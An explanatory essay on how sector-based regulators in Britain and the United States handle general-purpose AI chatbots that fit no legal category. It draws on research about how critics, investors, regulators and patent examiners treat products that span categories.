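# How sector-based regulators handle general-purpose AI that fits no category

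## Why does general-purpose AI fit no regulator's category?

Many governments have no separate regulator for artificial intelligence and leave it to sectoral regulators, public bodies whose powers each cover one field, such as medical devices, banks or vehicles. Each regulator deals with AI used in its own field. This works fairly smoothly for a program that reads X-rays or scores loan applications, but less smoothly for general-purpose AI. That term means a model, or a product built on one, such as ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks and was not made for any particular one. Legislators drew most regulatory perimeters, the legal limits on what a regulator may supervise, around things with a recognizable purpose.

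### From the model to the user

The underlying model, often called a foundation model, usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, describes three common arrangements. A company may build the whole system in-house. It may send its customers' requests to another firm's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Or a supplier may adapt a model for the company, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of data).

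Typically, a developer trains the model, a product maker turns it into an app with its own name and instructions, and a user types a question. Sometimes one company does the first two jobs, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When they are separate companies, the developer knows how it trained the model but may not know that a clinic is using it, while the product maker knows about the clinic but cannot inspect the training data. Only the user knows what the question is for. Brown warns that a small firm selling to the public may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what it sells, and that firm is often the one a sectoral regulator can reach.

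### One chatbot, three questions

A user might ask the same general chatbot whether a chest pain needs an ambulance, whether to move a pension to another scheme, and whether they can keep driving with an orange light on the dashboard. These questions fall in three regulated fields, and the regulator's power over a product has a different basis in each. In medicine it depends on the product's intended use, in finance on whether the product involves a listed activity, and in vehicle safety on the type of product.

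In Britain, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on AI tools that listen to consultations and write them up, reproduces the legal definition. Intended use is the purpose presented in the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional materials. If that purpose includes diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, the software is a medical device, and its maker needs evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. Two of the MHRA's examples describe note-taking tools with identical functions. The tool offered as a way to summarize a conversation is not a device, but the one advertised as a tool that "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is.

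The chatbot's developer can therefore say that it sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims. British regulators have largely accepted that answer. According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), general-purpose models are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices" if their developers make no such claims. But a disclaimer does not exempt a company that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, such as on its website or in a sales presentation.

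American law is slightly less favourable to the developer than British law. The federal definition, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), depends on "objective intent", which a regulator may infer from a product's design or the circumstances of its distribution as well as from advertising. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it never advertised. A safe harbour protects firms that merely know that health care providers are putting a device to a new use, but it covers only devices that the regulator has already authorized or exempted from review, and a general chatbot is neither. Knowing how many users ask about symptoms can therefore count against a developer, but this knowledge is only evidence of intent, and an agency would still have to argue the case.

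The pension question involves an activity listed under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Firms need authorization to carry on listed activities as a business, and these include consumer lending, investment advice and advice on some pension transfers. Whether a firm needs authorization depends much more on what it does than on what it calls its product. A reply that recommends leaving one particular scheme for another looks a lot like advice. The developer can respond that the chatbot offers general information and recommends nothing, and that the company never took the user on as a client. Officials do not regard the matter as settled. MLex's *UK govt accepts call for regulators to clarify AI rules* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the government accepted a plan that calls for a review of whether the regulatory perimeter should change for AI-generated financial guidance.

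Legal authority over the warning light depends on the type of product. Aviation authorities likewise certify aircraft and their parts. The American road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has power over the design, construction and performance of "a motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment", according to a proposed bulletin from NHTSA (2016). The statute's definitions of "defect" and "manufacturer", reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30102*, also refer to motor vehicles and their equipment, and a chatbot on a phone does not seem to be either.

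The boundary of that category is still unclear. The law firm K&L Gates (2016) read the draft bulletin as claiming authority over software such as mobile apps, and perhaps over software that connects outside devices to a car. Several commenters wanted more thought given to software and cybersecurity, and NHTSA narrowed the final version to automated safety technologies while insisting that cybersecurity remained within its authority. In a footnote, NHTSA (2016) postponed setting the criteria for which devices count as equipment. A chatbot that a carmaker builds into the dashboard and that reads the car's fault codes seems fairly likely to count as equipment, but the same model is unlikely to count when it answers a typed description of an orange warning light.

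So the developer has much the same defence each time, that it offered a tool for almost anything and the user supplied the purpose. The maker of a single-purpose product decides what it is for before selling it, so a regulator can examine that purpose in advance. Users decide what a general chatbot is for after its release, message by message, in conversations that no regulator sees.

### Underlap, overlap and exclusion

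"Fits no category" can describe different legal situations. The simplest is underlap, where no agency has authority. Britain's Online Safety Act provides a small example. It covered services that put users in contact with one another, search services and pornography sites. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, acknowledged a "potential gap" for chatbots that involve neither contact between users nor live search, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). By May 2026 the government had taken powers to bring "unregulated chatbots" into scope, according to a Commons exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

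General-purpose AI can also create overlap, where several agencies have authority over the same thing. In *The AI Gambit*, Kaleka (2024) expects general-purpose systems to fall within several British regulators' remits at once, leaving people unsure who is responsible. Brown gives the example of a developer who makes a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and buys in a voice recognition model so that doctors can dictate comments. The MHRA assesses the tool's safety, the Care Quality Commission takes an interest in it when inspecting the hospital, and the data protection and equality regulators may ask for documentation on the models.

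Overlap and underlap can also occur together, when several regulators cover a product but none covers the risk that matters most to the person using it. This is probably the usual position of a general chatbot. A conversation about chest pain contains personal data, so a data protection authority can act even where the medical regulator cannot. In 2023 the Italian authority blocked ChatGPT from processing Italians' data until OpenAI had added privacy information, user controls and better protection for children. None of those conditions concerned the quality of the chatbot's medical answers.

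Other products fall squarely within a regulator's field, but its rules expressly exclude them. The MHRA's guidance lists five kinds of note-taking tool that are used in clinics but are not medical devices, including one that drafts discharge letters from a patient's record for a clinician to check. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, the MHRA's report on a February 2026 meeting of regulators, clinicians and companies, notes that makers of such tools have no duty under the device rules to monitor them after release. The MHRA excluded these tools deliberately, and it may well have been right to do so where a clinician reads every draft.

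### Products with a narrower purpose

Much of the difficulty goes away once someone builds a specialized product on the general model, because the maker names a purpose and the ordinary rules then apply. The MHRA considers a language model likely to be a medical device if a company has developed, adapted or directed it toward a medical purpose. The maker of TORTUS, a note-taking tool for clinicians that runs on a large language model, already declares it a Class I device, the lowest risk class.

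Some products are still hard to classify. Numan, a digital health company, sells an AI health coach as a wellness tool, but participants in the MHRA workshop thought it might approach the boundary once it began to explain a user's own blood test results. ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health space inside a general chatbot, is even harder to classify.

A product that fits a regulator's category does not guarantee much scrutiny of the model underneath. The product maker must show that its software meets quality standards, which the MHRA concedes "may prove troublesome" when the model's documentation does not exist or is held by someone else. The model's breadth can also take a product beyond its intended purpose. In the agency's trials, reported in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, devices built on language models could begin to perform unintended functions when they lacked active guardrails.

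The workshop participants warned that general chatbots could draw patients away from regulated medical ones. A company that keeps its medical chatbot within its approved purpose has to make it refuse some questions, which may annoy users, while a general chatbot may answer freely. The participants recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. These were opinions from one meeting, some from people with regulated products to sell, and the report has no figures on whether patients do switch. Still, patients have a clear incentive to switch, and if they did, companies would lose users because they had declared a medical purpose.

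### Who relies on existing regulators, and why

The United States and the United Kingdom both relied mainly on existing regulators in their 2026 official statements. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress against setting up a new federal agency to write rules for AI, and prefers to leave the work to existing regulators that know their sectors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the framework creates no legal obligations. The US approach is also not purely sectoral, since an executive order in June gave developers of the most advanced models the option of a review by federal cybersecurity agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

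British ministers describe their policy as regulation "at the point of use". In January 2026, Kendall and Kyle wrote to regulators asking them to publish plans by May, with steps such as guidance on how existing rules apply to AI in their remits (*How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). A minister told the House of Lords in June that the letter went to 19 regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another minister defended "context-specific regulation" in the Lords on 16 July (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five days later, the government announced that it would scrap the technology ministry and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies across sectors.

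One argument for the sectoral approach is that existing regulators are "best placed to understand the risks and the context" of AI in their sectors, as a minister said in a January debate that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Context matters because a summarizing error that is harmless in meeting minutes can be dangerous in a record of a patient's allergies, and a medical regulator is well equipped to tell the difference. Another argument is that separate rules for AI would duplicate existing ones. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a company's legal liabilities are the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. On that view, a lender that discriminates already breaks the law, and a second rulebook for lenders that use AI would mostly add paperwork.

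Critics reply that the existing regulators do not cover the whole economy. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing a 2023 paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists recruitment, retail and parts of the public sector among the areas with patchy oversight or none. Capacity is also a concern. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits that touch AI, that none is dedicated to it, and that witnesses told MPs money was the main obstacle to regulating it. A new AI regulator would also need money, so this objection does not by itself favour one design over another.

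The complaint that nobody oversees AI as a whole is harder to answer. Ministers say they will legislate wherever they find a gap. Yet Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen any review of where the gaps on AI were, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for their own. He also said that most British regulatory regimes check compliance after release. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release, but it cannot compel companies to take part, as a peer pointed out in the July exchange.

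The objection in the Ada Lovelace paper that bears most directly on general-purpose models is that regulators may struggle to reach the companies at the top of the supply chain, which are best able to fix a problem. That leaves responsibility with whoever uses the tool. Ministers cite AI's general-purpose nature as the reason to regulate at the point of use, which assumes that the user is already supervised by a regulator. This is true of a hospital that buys a note-taking tool or a bank that automates its lending, but not of a person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

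### What would count as too little scrutiny

General-purpose AI spans categories, meaning it belongs partly to several established categories and fully to none. This poor fit does not tell us how regulators will behave. An official might not examine a general-purpose model because it falls in nobody's specialty, and this neglect would leave it with too little scrutiny. Or the official might examine the model and then penalize it for spanning categories by rating it lower, delaying it or refusing it. Such a penalty could cause general-purpose models more trouble than their narrower rivals face.

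Under-scrutiny here means less official examination than a single-purpose product with the same use and risk would get. A chatbot's answers about chest pain are compared with a dedicated symptom checker, its pension answers with an automated advice service, and its answers about a car's warning light with an app that explains car faults. A missing rule is not enough to establish under-scrutiny, because if no agency would examine the car-fault app either, the chatbot gets no easier treatment. A chatbot can also be under-scrutinized when three regulators take an interest in it, if none of them asks for the clinical evidence that a symptom checker's maker must produce.

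The question is whether regulators examine general-purpose models less than single-purpose tools that pose the same risk. If they do, the reason may be that these models span several categories, but tight budgets and deliberate policy might explain it just as well. Matching the two for risk is difficult because a general chatbot may make different mistakes from a dedicated tool and may reach far more people.

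## How do audiences treat things that span categories?

For more than 25 years, sociologists and management researchers have studied what happens to products and companies that belong partly to several categories. They call the people who judge a product its "audience", usually customers, investors or critics. *Multiple category memberships in markets* (Hsu, Hannan and Kocak, 2009) also lists certification agencies and government institutions, so the theory covers regulators, at least on paper. But most of the evidence concerns people with far less formal power, such as film critics and eBay bidders. The best-known finding, about the share prices of American companies, has held up badly.

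### Wall Street's specialists

Securities analysts study public companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. They tend to specialize by industry, so a company with businesses in several industries may have no obvious analyst to cover it. Zuckerman (1999) argued in *The categorical imperative* that this can cost such a company money, because investors rely on analysts much as filmgoers rely on critics.

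The argument divides an audience's choice into two stages. As Hsu (2006) summarizes it in *Jacks of all trades and masters of none*, a producer must first gain the audience's attention and then show that its product is appealing. An investor cannot examine every company on the stock market, and familiar categories help narrow the list to a few that seem worth considering. The investor then compares those few, and at that point a company may benefit from being unlike its rivals. A company that fits no category may never reach that comparison, even if it is very good.

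Zuckerman tested the idea on public American firms from 1985 to 1994, comparing the industries each firm operated in with the industries its analysts specialized in. The test treated coverage as a matter of degree. If a firm makes both chemicals and medicines but only chemicals analysts follow it, it lacks specialist coverage in medicines, however many chemicals analysts write about it. Zuckerman reported that the less the specialists in a firm's industries covered it, the larger the discount at which its shares traded. On this interpretation, missing coverage was a symptom of confusion about what the firm was, and the confusion depressed demand for its shares.

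The analysts neglect the firm, perhaps without ever having formed an opinion of it, and investors then penalize it by paying less for its shares.

A firm needs analysts' attention but would often prefer to avoid a regulator's. If a medical regulator never examines a general chatbot, people can go on asking it about chest pain, and its developer saves the cost of producing clinical evidence. Neglect hurts the developer only if the product needs approval before it goes on sale, because an application that nobody reviews keeps it off the market. Most British regimes check compliance only after release, so neglect under them would usually benefit the developer.

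### A replication that mostly failed

Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the stock-market study's three sets of results. Zuckerman shared the original data, which helped them trace the failures to a coding error in the original work and differences between the datasets on analysts.

Goldfarb and Yan also asked whether the discount would have appeared if a researcher had made other reasonable choices, such as which analysts to count as specialists and how to value a firm with several businesses. They tested the theory across a broad set of plausible assumptions, using what they call epistemic maps, and also on a later period. The results were not robust. They concluded that the data offer "little evidence to support strategic recommendations", so on this evidence a firm has no good reason to court the specialists in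 its industries.

The discount should therefore no longer count as an established fact. Because the result depends on particular assumptions, it gives little reason to expect the same discount in another market, let alone in a government agency. That is a bigger problem than a coding error, which other researchers could have corrected.

Part of the theory has not been refuted. Goldfarb and Yan did not show that the discount was zero, and one set of results did reproduce. Their conclusions also mainly concern the link between missing coverage and a firm's value. Analysts might still overlook firms that span industries even if investors do not mind, and the analysts' behaviour is more relevant to regulators. The two-stage account remains a plausible description of how busy people choose, but it needs other evidence.

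That support is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Hsu and colleagues, for example, write that audiences tend either to ignore producers that span categories or to devalue them openly. They cite three works for the claim that audiences devalue these producers, but only Zuckerman's 1999 study for the claim that audiences ignore them.

### What film critics notice and what they like

Films allow a better test of the two-stage account because critics leave separate evidence of attention and approval. By the time a film opens, a critic has usually decided whether to review it, but the critic rates it only after seeing it.

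Hsu studied 949 films released in the United States between April 2000 and December 2003, counting how many of 17 genres each film was assigned across three film websites. The average was about three and the maximum was nine. The analysis controlled for the film's budget, stars, director and distributor, the number of cinemas it opened in, and competition from similar films.

Hsu's estimates imply that a film with twice as many genres as an otherwise similar film got roughly a third more reviews from professional critics, although this result only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. This is evidence against the idea that spanning genres leads to neglect. Those critics rated the film with more genres about 0.7 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 10 where the average film scored 5.2. Ordinary users of the Internet Movie Database rated it about 0.4 points lower.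 Neither the number of users who voted nor the film's box office takings differed significantly.

So the critics penalized films that spanned several genres but did not neglect them. Hsu's explanation for the attention is that each extra genre adds another group of potential viewers, and critics choose films that will interest their readers. In an exploratory analysis of daily newspapers, a film's breadth had more influence on critics at papers with larger circulations.

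Hsu also measured how much the three websites agreed about a film's genres. They nearly agreed about *Zoolander*, which all three called a comedy and one also called a crime film, but hardly agreed about *Swordfish*, to which they gave six genres between them. Films with more agreement got more reviews from critics and higher ratings. Once Hsu took agreement into account, the number of genres no longer had a significant effect on ratings, and its positive effect on the number of reviews became larger.

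General-purpose AI has both features. A chatbot that touches on health, money and driving may interest several agencies, but each may stay away because it is unclear whether the chatbot is a medical device. The comparison with film critics is loose, since a critic can review anything and an agency has to stay within its legal powers. Part of Hsu's result may also simply reflect critics correctly judging muddled films that were both hard to classify and bad.

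Hsu and colleagues returned to the subject with 398 films from 2002 and 2003 and a finer measure of breadth. They gave a genre more weight if more of the websites had assigned it, and then calculated

breadth = 1 − Σp²,

where p is each genre's share of the film's total weight. A film in a single genre scores 0 and a film split evenly between two scores 0.5. Greater breadth went with fewer positive reviews from leading critics and with lower ratings from both other critics and the public.

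This time broad films also earned less. The model implies that a film split evenly between two genres would take about 65% less at the box office than a single-genre film with similar resources, after adjusting for each genre's popularity. Without that adjustment, the gap is about a third. These large gaps contrast with Hsu's earlier finding of no significant effect on takings, which came from a bigger sample covering the same two years. Different measures of breadth may explain the discrepancy. Both studies found lower ratings for broad films, so that finding deserves more confidence than the lost revenue.

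### Confusion or weaker skill?

Critics might give broad films lower ratings because audiences judge a product by how well it matches a category they know, and a mixture matches none of them closely. Or the films may be worse, because a producer with limited time and money does each thing less well after taking on several. Similarly, a regulator is right to mark down a general-purpose product if it really is worse at the task, but is making a mistake if the low mark comes from confusion about what the product is.

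Hsu and colleagues looked for both mechanisms in 1,444 eBay auctions that ended on 31 August 2001. The auctions came from 935 sellers in 23 categories, including US coins, model trains, Elvis memorabilia and "weird stuff". eBay sellers choose their own categories, and the title of each listing roughly indicates how well the seller knows the buyers. Coin collectors, for instance, want to see a coin's grade, so a seller who writes only that it is "nice" tells them very little.

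Sellers who had items in two or more categories that day were less likely to use a category's acronyms or its terms for quality in their titles. Their odds of a sale were also about 44% lower than those of single-category sellers, after controlling for reputation, the number of items on offer and the category itself. The weaker titles fit the skill explanation, but they account for only a small part of the gap, since controlling for title quality barely shrank it. Photographs, descriptions or starting prices may also have been worse.

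Sellers who had traded in several categories over the previous 17 months wrote titles that were no worse than anyone else's, but their odds of a sale were about 41% lower. This effect was concentrated in categories where many bidders had usernames like "elvis\*fan" or "trainman1", which the researchers treated as a sign of a strong shared identity. Buyers could look up a seller's past transactions, and enthusiasts seem to have held selling across categories against the seller. Differences in sellers' experience and number of repeat customers did not explain the result.

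*"Actual" and Perceptual Effects of Category Spanning* separates the two mechanisms more cleanly by comparing critics' ratings of the same wines in blind tastings and in tastings where they knew the producer. The blind rating reflects the wine itself, so any further difference must come from what the critics know or believe about the winery. Wineries that spanned several styles got lower ratings when the critics knew who they were, even after the researchers controlled for the blind ratings. Confusion, or at least prejudice against generalists, can therefore lower an expert's opinion of a product whose quality has not changed.

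The skill explanation may not apply well to AI. It assumes that generalists and specialists have similar resources, and both film papers make an exception for markets where large producers gain an advantage from their size. The developer of a foundation model may have this advantage, because it can spend far more on one model than the maker of a symptom checker can spend on its whole product. It's quite possible that a general chatbot answers medical questions better than a specialized tool does. A regulator would have to test the two against each other rather than infer the answer from the chatbot's breadth.

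### Audiences that prefer a mixture

Some audiences like things that are hard to classify. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Pontikes, 2012), a study of the software industry, distinguished "market-takers" from "market-makers". Market-takers, such as customers, use existing labels to find and assess companies, and a vague label makes a company less appealing to them. Market-makers, such as venture capitalists, hope to shape how the market develops, and they can find a vague label attractive because it leaves a company room to change direction.

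Regulators can be in either position. An official who applies the statutory definition of a medical device takes the categories as given and has the same reasons as a customer to dislike ambiguity. An official reviewing where the regulatory perimeter should lie, as the British government has agreed to do for AI-generated financial guidance, has some power to redraw the categories. A product that fits none of them may be useful to that official as a test case, though probably not for the reasons it would appeal to a venture capitalist.

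Paolella and Durand (2016), in *Category spanning, evaluation, and performance*, studied corporate law firms in London, New York and Paris from 2000 to 2010 and found that firms working across several areas of law received better evaluations. They argued that the effect of spanning depends on the clients' "theory of value", meaning their idea of what makes a service good, and that clients who expect more sophisticated services value breadth more. A company planning a merger, for example, may face questions of tax, employment and competition law at once, and would probably rather hire one firm than three.

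Things that span categories do not always confuse people. Wry, Lounsbury and Jennings (2014) argued in *Hybrid Vigor*, a study of how nanotechnology companies raise venture capital, that people often make sense of a mixture by treating one category as the anchor and the other as a modifier. By this reasoning, a musical Western is easy to understand because it's a Western with songs. A note-taking tool for doctors also has an obvious anchor, but a general chatbot does not, unless people come to recognize "chatbot" as a category.

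Categories can shift, and for the public this has arguably happened already with general-purpose AI. Hsu describes research by Rao, Monin and Durand on French chefs who mixed classical and nouvelle cuisine. The Michelin guide penalized these chefs, but the penalty weakened as beliefs about the two styles changed. A restaurant guide can revise its ratings with each edition, whereas a regulator may have to wait for new legislation.

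Zuckerman later revised the theory to allow for such cases. *The Categorical Imperative Revisited* (Zuckerman, 2017) describes categories as tools that audiences use to sort and screen their options. The pressure to conform then depends on what the audience wants and values, and on how easily people can try something unconventional and learn from it. This is more plausible than a general rule that audiences punish misfits, but it is harder to test. Unless researchers specify in advance what the audience wants, they can fit almost any result to some account of it.

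### When to expect neglect, penalty or reward

The evidence on whether spanning categories hurts or helps is mixed. *Dazed and Confused*, a study of blockchain ventures, reports that of more than 90 earlier studies, fewer than half found a negative effect and more than a third found a positive one. *When does category spanning hurt or help producers?* (Ahn et al., 2026), a meta-analysis covering 25 years of studies, found no effect on average. So without further information, we should not assume that spanning categories hurts a product.

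The effect of spanning categories varies a good deal around the average. Ahn and colleagues found that spanning did more harm when the system of categories was bounded, when third parties rather than insiders assigned the categories, when a single product spanned them rather than a producer with several products, and when the spanning happened all at once rather than over time. They suggest that spanning affects an audience's judgement when it is conspicuous, and that producers do better when they can control how the audience learns of the spanning.

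A general chatbot seems to meet most of these conditions. It is a single product that covers medicine, finance and driving at once, and legal categories have firmer limits than film genres. It is less clear who assigns the category. A developer has a lot of control over that under the British rule on intended use, and rather less under the American one.

The blockchain study indicates that this control is worth having. It covers 2,688 proposals for new ventures between 2015 and 2018 and separates the categories that founders claimed from those that outsiders assigned. Ventures raised less money when outsiders placed them in several categories. As founders claimed more categories, funding rose up to a point and then fell. The most successful ventures were ones that outsiders saw as very focused and founders described as moderately broad.

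Kovacs and Hannan, in *Category Spanning, Distance, and Appeal*, argue that the penalty for spanning categories is more severe when the categories are far apart and have sharp boundaries. *The consequences of category spanning depend on contrast* (2010) predicts only a slight penalty when the boundaries are fuzzy. Medical devices, pension advice and vehicle equipment are far apart, and lawyers have worked hard to sharpen their boundaries.

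The basis of the categories may also matter. Piazzai (2018), in *The Cognitive Infrastructures of Markets*, studied ratings on a music website and distinguished categories that group things by type from categories that group them by the goal they serve. Spanning several goals lowered a record's ratings. Spanning several types had a U-shaped effect, with ratings lowest at a moderate amount of spanning. Medical device law is closer to a goal-based system and vehicle law to a type-based one, so their regulators might react differently to the same chatbot, but music ratings are weak evidence for that.

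Expertise appears to reduce the penalty for spanning categories. *Valuing Spanners* combines data on more than 29,000 venture capital deals with two experiments. Companies that spanned subcategories received lower valuations, but the effect was weaker among more expert investors. A regulator whose staff understand foundation models might therefore have less trouble dealing with one. Expertise in a single industry might not help, because in Zuckerman's original account, analysts left firms that spanned industries to others precisely because they specialized in one.

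Audiences are most likely to neglect things that span categories when they can choose what to examine, have more candidates than time, and lose nothing by skipping a difficult one. Film critics had many films to choose from, yet they reviewed films that spanned genres more often, probably because those films interested more of their readers. An agency gains much less from looking beyond its usual field, and it risks a legal challenge if it exceeds its powers.

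A penalty requires someone to judge the product, usually by comparing it with something else. Hsu and colleagues predict a disadvantage for generalists only where every category has at least one specialist. A symptom checker can be the specialist against which a chatbot's medical answers are compared. But if a cancer patient asks whether to draw a pension early, there may be no specialized product that answers the whole question, in which case a regulator would have no obvious standard for judging the chatbot.

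Audiences reward a combination of categories only if they want it. A hospital manager buying one tool for many kinds of paperwork could value breadth, as the law firms' clients did. A regulator has little reason to, because its job is to prevent harm and every additional use is something else to check. Realistically, then, a regulator will either neglect the tool or penalize it, and which it does may depend on its procedures. An agency that must rule on an application can delay or refuse it, but an agency that looks for problems after release can ignore the tool and examine other products.

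## Do regulators ignore or penalize what spans their categories?

In Zuckerman's theory, neglect costs a firm money on the stock market, but neglect by regulators can save it money. The people who use its product then run a risk that no official has examined.

A neglected firm's incentive to change also depends on who is neglecting it. A firm that analysts ignore has an interest in becoming easier to classify, which it could do by selling a division or describing its business more plainly. A firm that regulators overlook has no such incentive and may prefer to stay hard to classify. Its customers are unlikely to object, since they cannot easily tell that nobody has checked the product until something goes wrong. A gap in supervision could therefore last much longer than a gap in analysts' coverage.

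Some firms want a regulator's attention. The economist Ariel Dora Stern, answering questions about medical devices for IGERT, an American graduate training programme, noted that approval of a new device often means, in practice, that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, will cover it. A developer hoping to sell to hospitals may therefore decide that approval is worth the trouble, while one selling subscriptions to the public benefits much less from it.

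### How swaps fell between three regulators

In the best-known case of regulatory neglect, American regulators left interest rate and currency swaps largely alone for years. *Derivatives and Deregulation* (Funk and Hirschman, 2014) traces the swaps' history.

In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends to the other. Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed $10 million at a rate that moves with the market and would rather pay a fixed one. It agrees to pay a bank 6% a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the market rate on the same amount. In practice, whichever owes more pays the difference. If the market rate rises to 8%, the bank pays the manufacturer $200,000 a year, which covers the extra interest on its loan.

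This contract resembles several older products. It involves interest payments, as a loan does, but nobody lends the $10 million. Currency swaps in fact grew out of pairs of loans that companies used in the 1970s to get around British exchange controls. The contract's value depends on later prices, like that of a future, but the parties negotiate in private rather than trading on an exchange. Its holder can make or lose money on it, as with a security, but nobody issues it to raise capital. In the United States, banking regulators dealt with loans, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) with futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with securities, so none of them had an obvious claim to swaps.

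The classification mattered because the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and deal in securities. As long as nobody treated swaps as securities, commercial banks could deal in them without breaking that law. Investment banks could sell the same contracts to the same corporate clients. According to Funk and Hirschman, the two kinds of bank ended up competing directly in a fast-growing market, and the rules separating them became harder to defend. Congress repealed the ban on common ownership of the two in 1999.

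Funk and Hirschman emphasize that an innovation can be ambiguous to regulators while everyone in the market understands it. Corporate treasurers who bought swaps, for example, knew what they were for. This differs from the research on films and eBay, where customers themselves were put off by products that spanned categories. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain knows what they want from it and doesn't need to know whether it is a medical device.

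"Neglect" describes the early years of this history better than the later ones. The CFTC examined swaps in the late 1980s, announced in 1989 that it would not regulate most of them as futures, and formally exempted them in 1993. When the agency's chair, Brooksley Born, reopened the question in 1998, other financial officials objected and Congress temporarily blocked new rules. A law passed in 2000 then put most swaps outside the agency's authority. By then the lack of supervision was deliberate policy, defended by an industry that had grown large without supervision.

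Early neglect may have made the later exclusion possible, but a single case cannot prove it. Banks had also lobbied against Glass–Steagall for many years, and from 1987 the Federal Reserve let some banks' affiliates do a limited amount of securities business. The separation between banking and securities might have collapsed without swaps, though probably more slowly.

The public's share of the risk became obvious in 2008, when the American government rescued AIG. The insurer had sold enormous amounts of cover through credit default swaps, a later type of swap that pays out when a borrower defaults. In 2010, Congress brought most swaps under federal regulation.

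### Diluted disapproval in the arms industry

A company can also escape criticism because people divide their attention among the different things it does. Someone who knows a company for its airliners, for example, may think less about its missiles. In *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, Vergne (2012) studied the disapproval that arms makers around the world attracted between 1996 and 2007. Selling weapons carries a stigma, but being in the industry did not automatically bring disapproval. People paid less attention to the stigma when a company straddled several categories.

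Vergne found that straddling categories made both good and bad opinions of a company milder. The effect varied with how prominent the categories were in people's minds, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed which ones were prominent.

A symptom checker offers only medical advice, so a dangerous answer reflects on the whole product. The same answer from a general chatbot is one failure among a vast number of conversations on subjects such as recipes and homework. This could soften criticism of the chatbot, at least until a widely reported death makes people think of it as a source of medical advice. However, Vergne measured what stakeholders in general thought of companies, and milder criticism does not necessarily mean fewer inspections. The comparison is most useful for agencies that set their priorities based on complaints and press coverage.

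### How supplement makers won their own category

Companies can also campaign for a better category. In *Playing Cat and Mouse*, Ozcan and Gurses drew on trade and academic journals, newspapers, books, six congressional hearings and 47 interviews to reconstruct how American makers of dietary supplements did this twice. In 1976, the makers got their products moved from the drug category to the food category. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both, resisted and tried to reclassify them. In 1994, the makers obtained a new category, and their market then grew very rapidly.

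The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 gave supplements lighter requirements than drugs. American drug makers must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. A company can sell most supplements without the FDA's approval, and the agency has to show that a product is unsafe to remove it. The label may say that the product supports a normal body function, but not that it treats a disease. A chatbot developer that offers health information while disclaiming any medical purpose is in a rather similar position.

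Ozcan and Gurses describe the route to this result as a power struggle. The supplement makers could not overrule the FDA, but Congress could, so the makers won over consumers, who then put pressure on Congress. The order in which they approached these groups mattered, as did tailoring the argument to each. They also tried to shape how people saw the product by distancing it from drugs, associating it with the category they wanted and choosing carefully which facts to present. To get a category of their own, they had to distance themselves from the FDA too, and they presented the change as innovation in the public interest.

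The FDA was at a disadvantage because regulators have limited ways to rally public support. The established companies were also divided, since some wanted to make supplements and others wanted to keep supplements out. Ozcan and Gurses think such splits give newcomers an opening.

The FDA paid close attention to supplements and did not delay them out of confusion, but it lost the fight over how to regulate them, and they received lighter oversight than it wanted. An agency can therefore examine a product too little even when its officials understood it from the start.

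Ozcan and Gurses chose a case in which the companies won, which tells us little about how often companies win. Their introduction includes counterexamples. The American market for electronic cigarettes was about $1.5 billion when new FDA rules took effect in May 2016. The rules classed e-cigarettes as tobacco products that need approval before sale, and were expected to block more than 99% of those on the market. Uber has argued that it is a technology company connecting riders to drivers and should not face the rules for taxis. Thousands of people protested when London moved to ban it in 2017. Popularity evidently helps companies in these disputes, but it does not guarantee them the category they want.

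### Broad inventions at the patent office

Patent offices are a good place to look for a penalty on inventions that span categories. The CFTC left swaps alone, but a patent examiner must decide on an application even when it is hard to classify, and the inventor has no patent until the office decides.

In *Risky Recombinations* (2017), Ferguson and Carnabuci studied applications to the European Patent Office, which publishes applications before deciding whether to grant them. Failed applications stay on the public record, so the researchers could compare them with successful ones. Most earlier research had looked only at granted patents, so it could not show whether examiners treated broad inventions differently.

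Ferguson and Carnabuci's online appendix to *Risky Recombinations* gives models of approval for 844,060 patent applications filed between 1983 and 2007. The researchers measured an application's breadth by the technology classes of the earlier work it cited. An application that cited only one class scored zero, and the score rose as the citations spread across more distinct fields. Broader applications were less likely to be approved, controlling for the filing year, the number of inventors, the number of earlier works cited and how active the field was.

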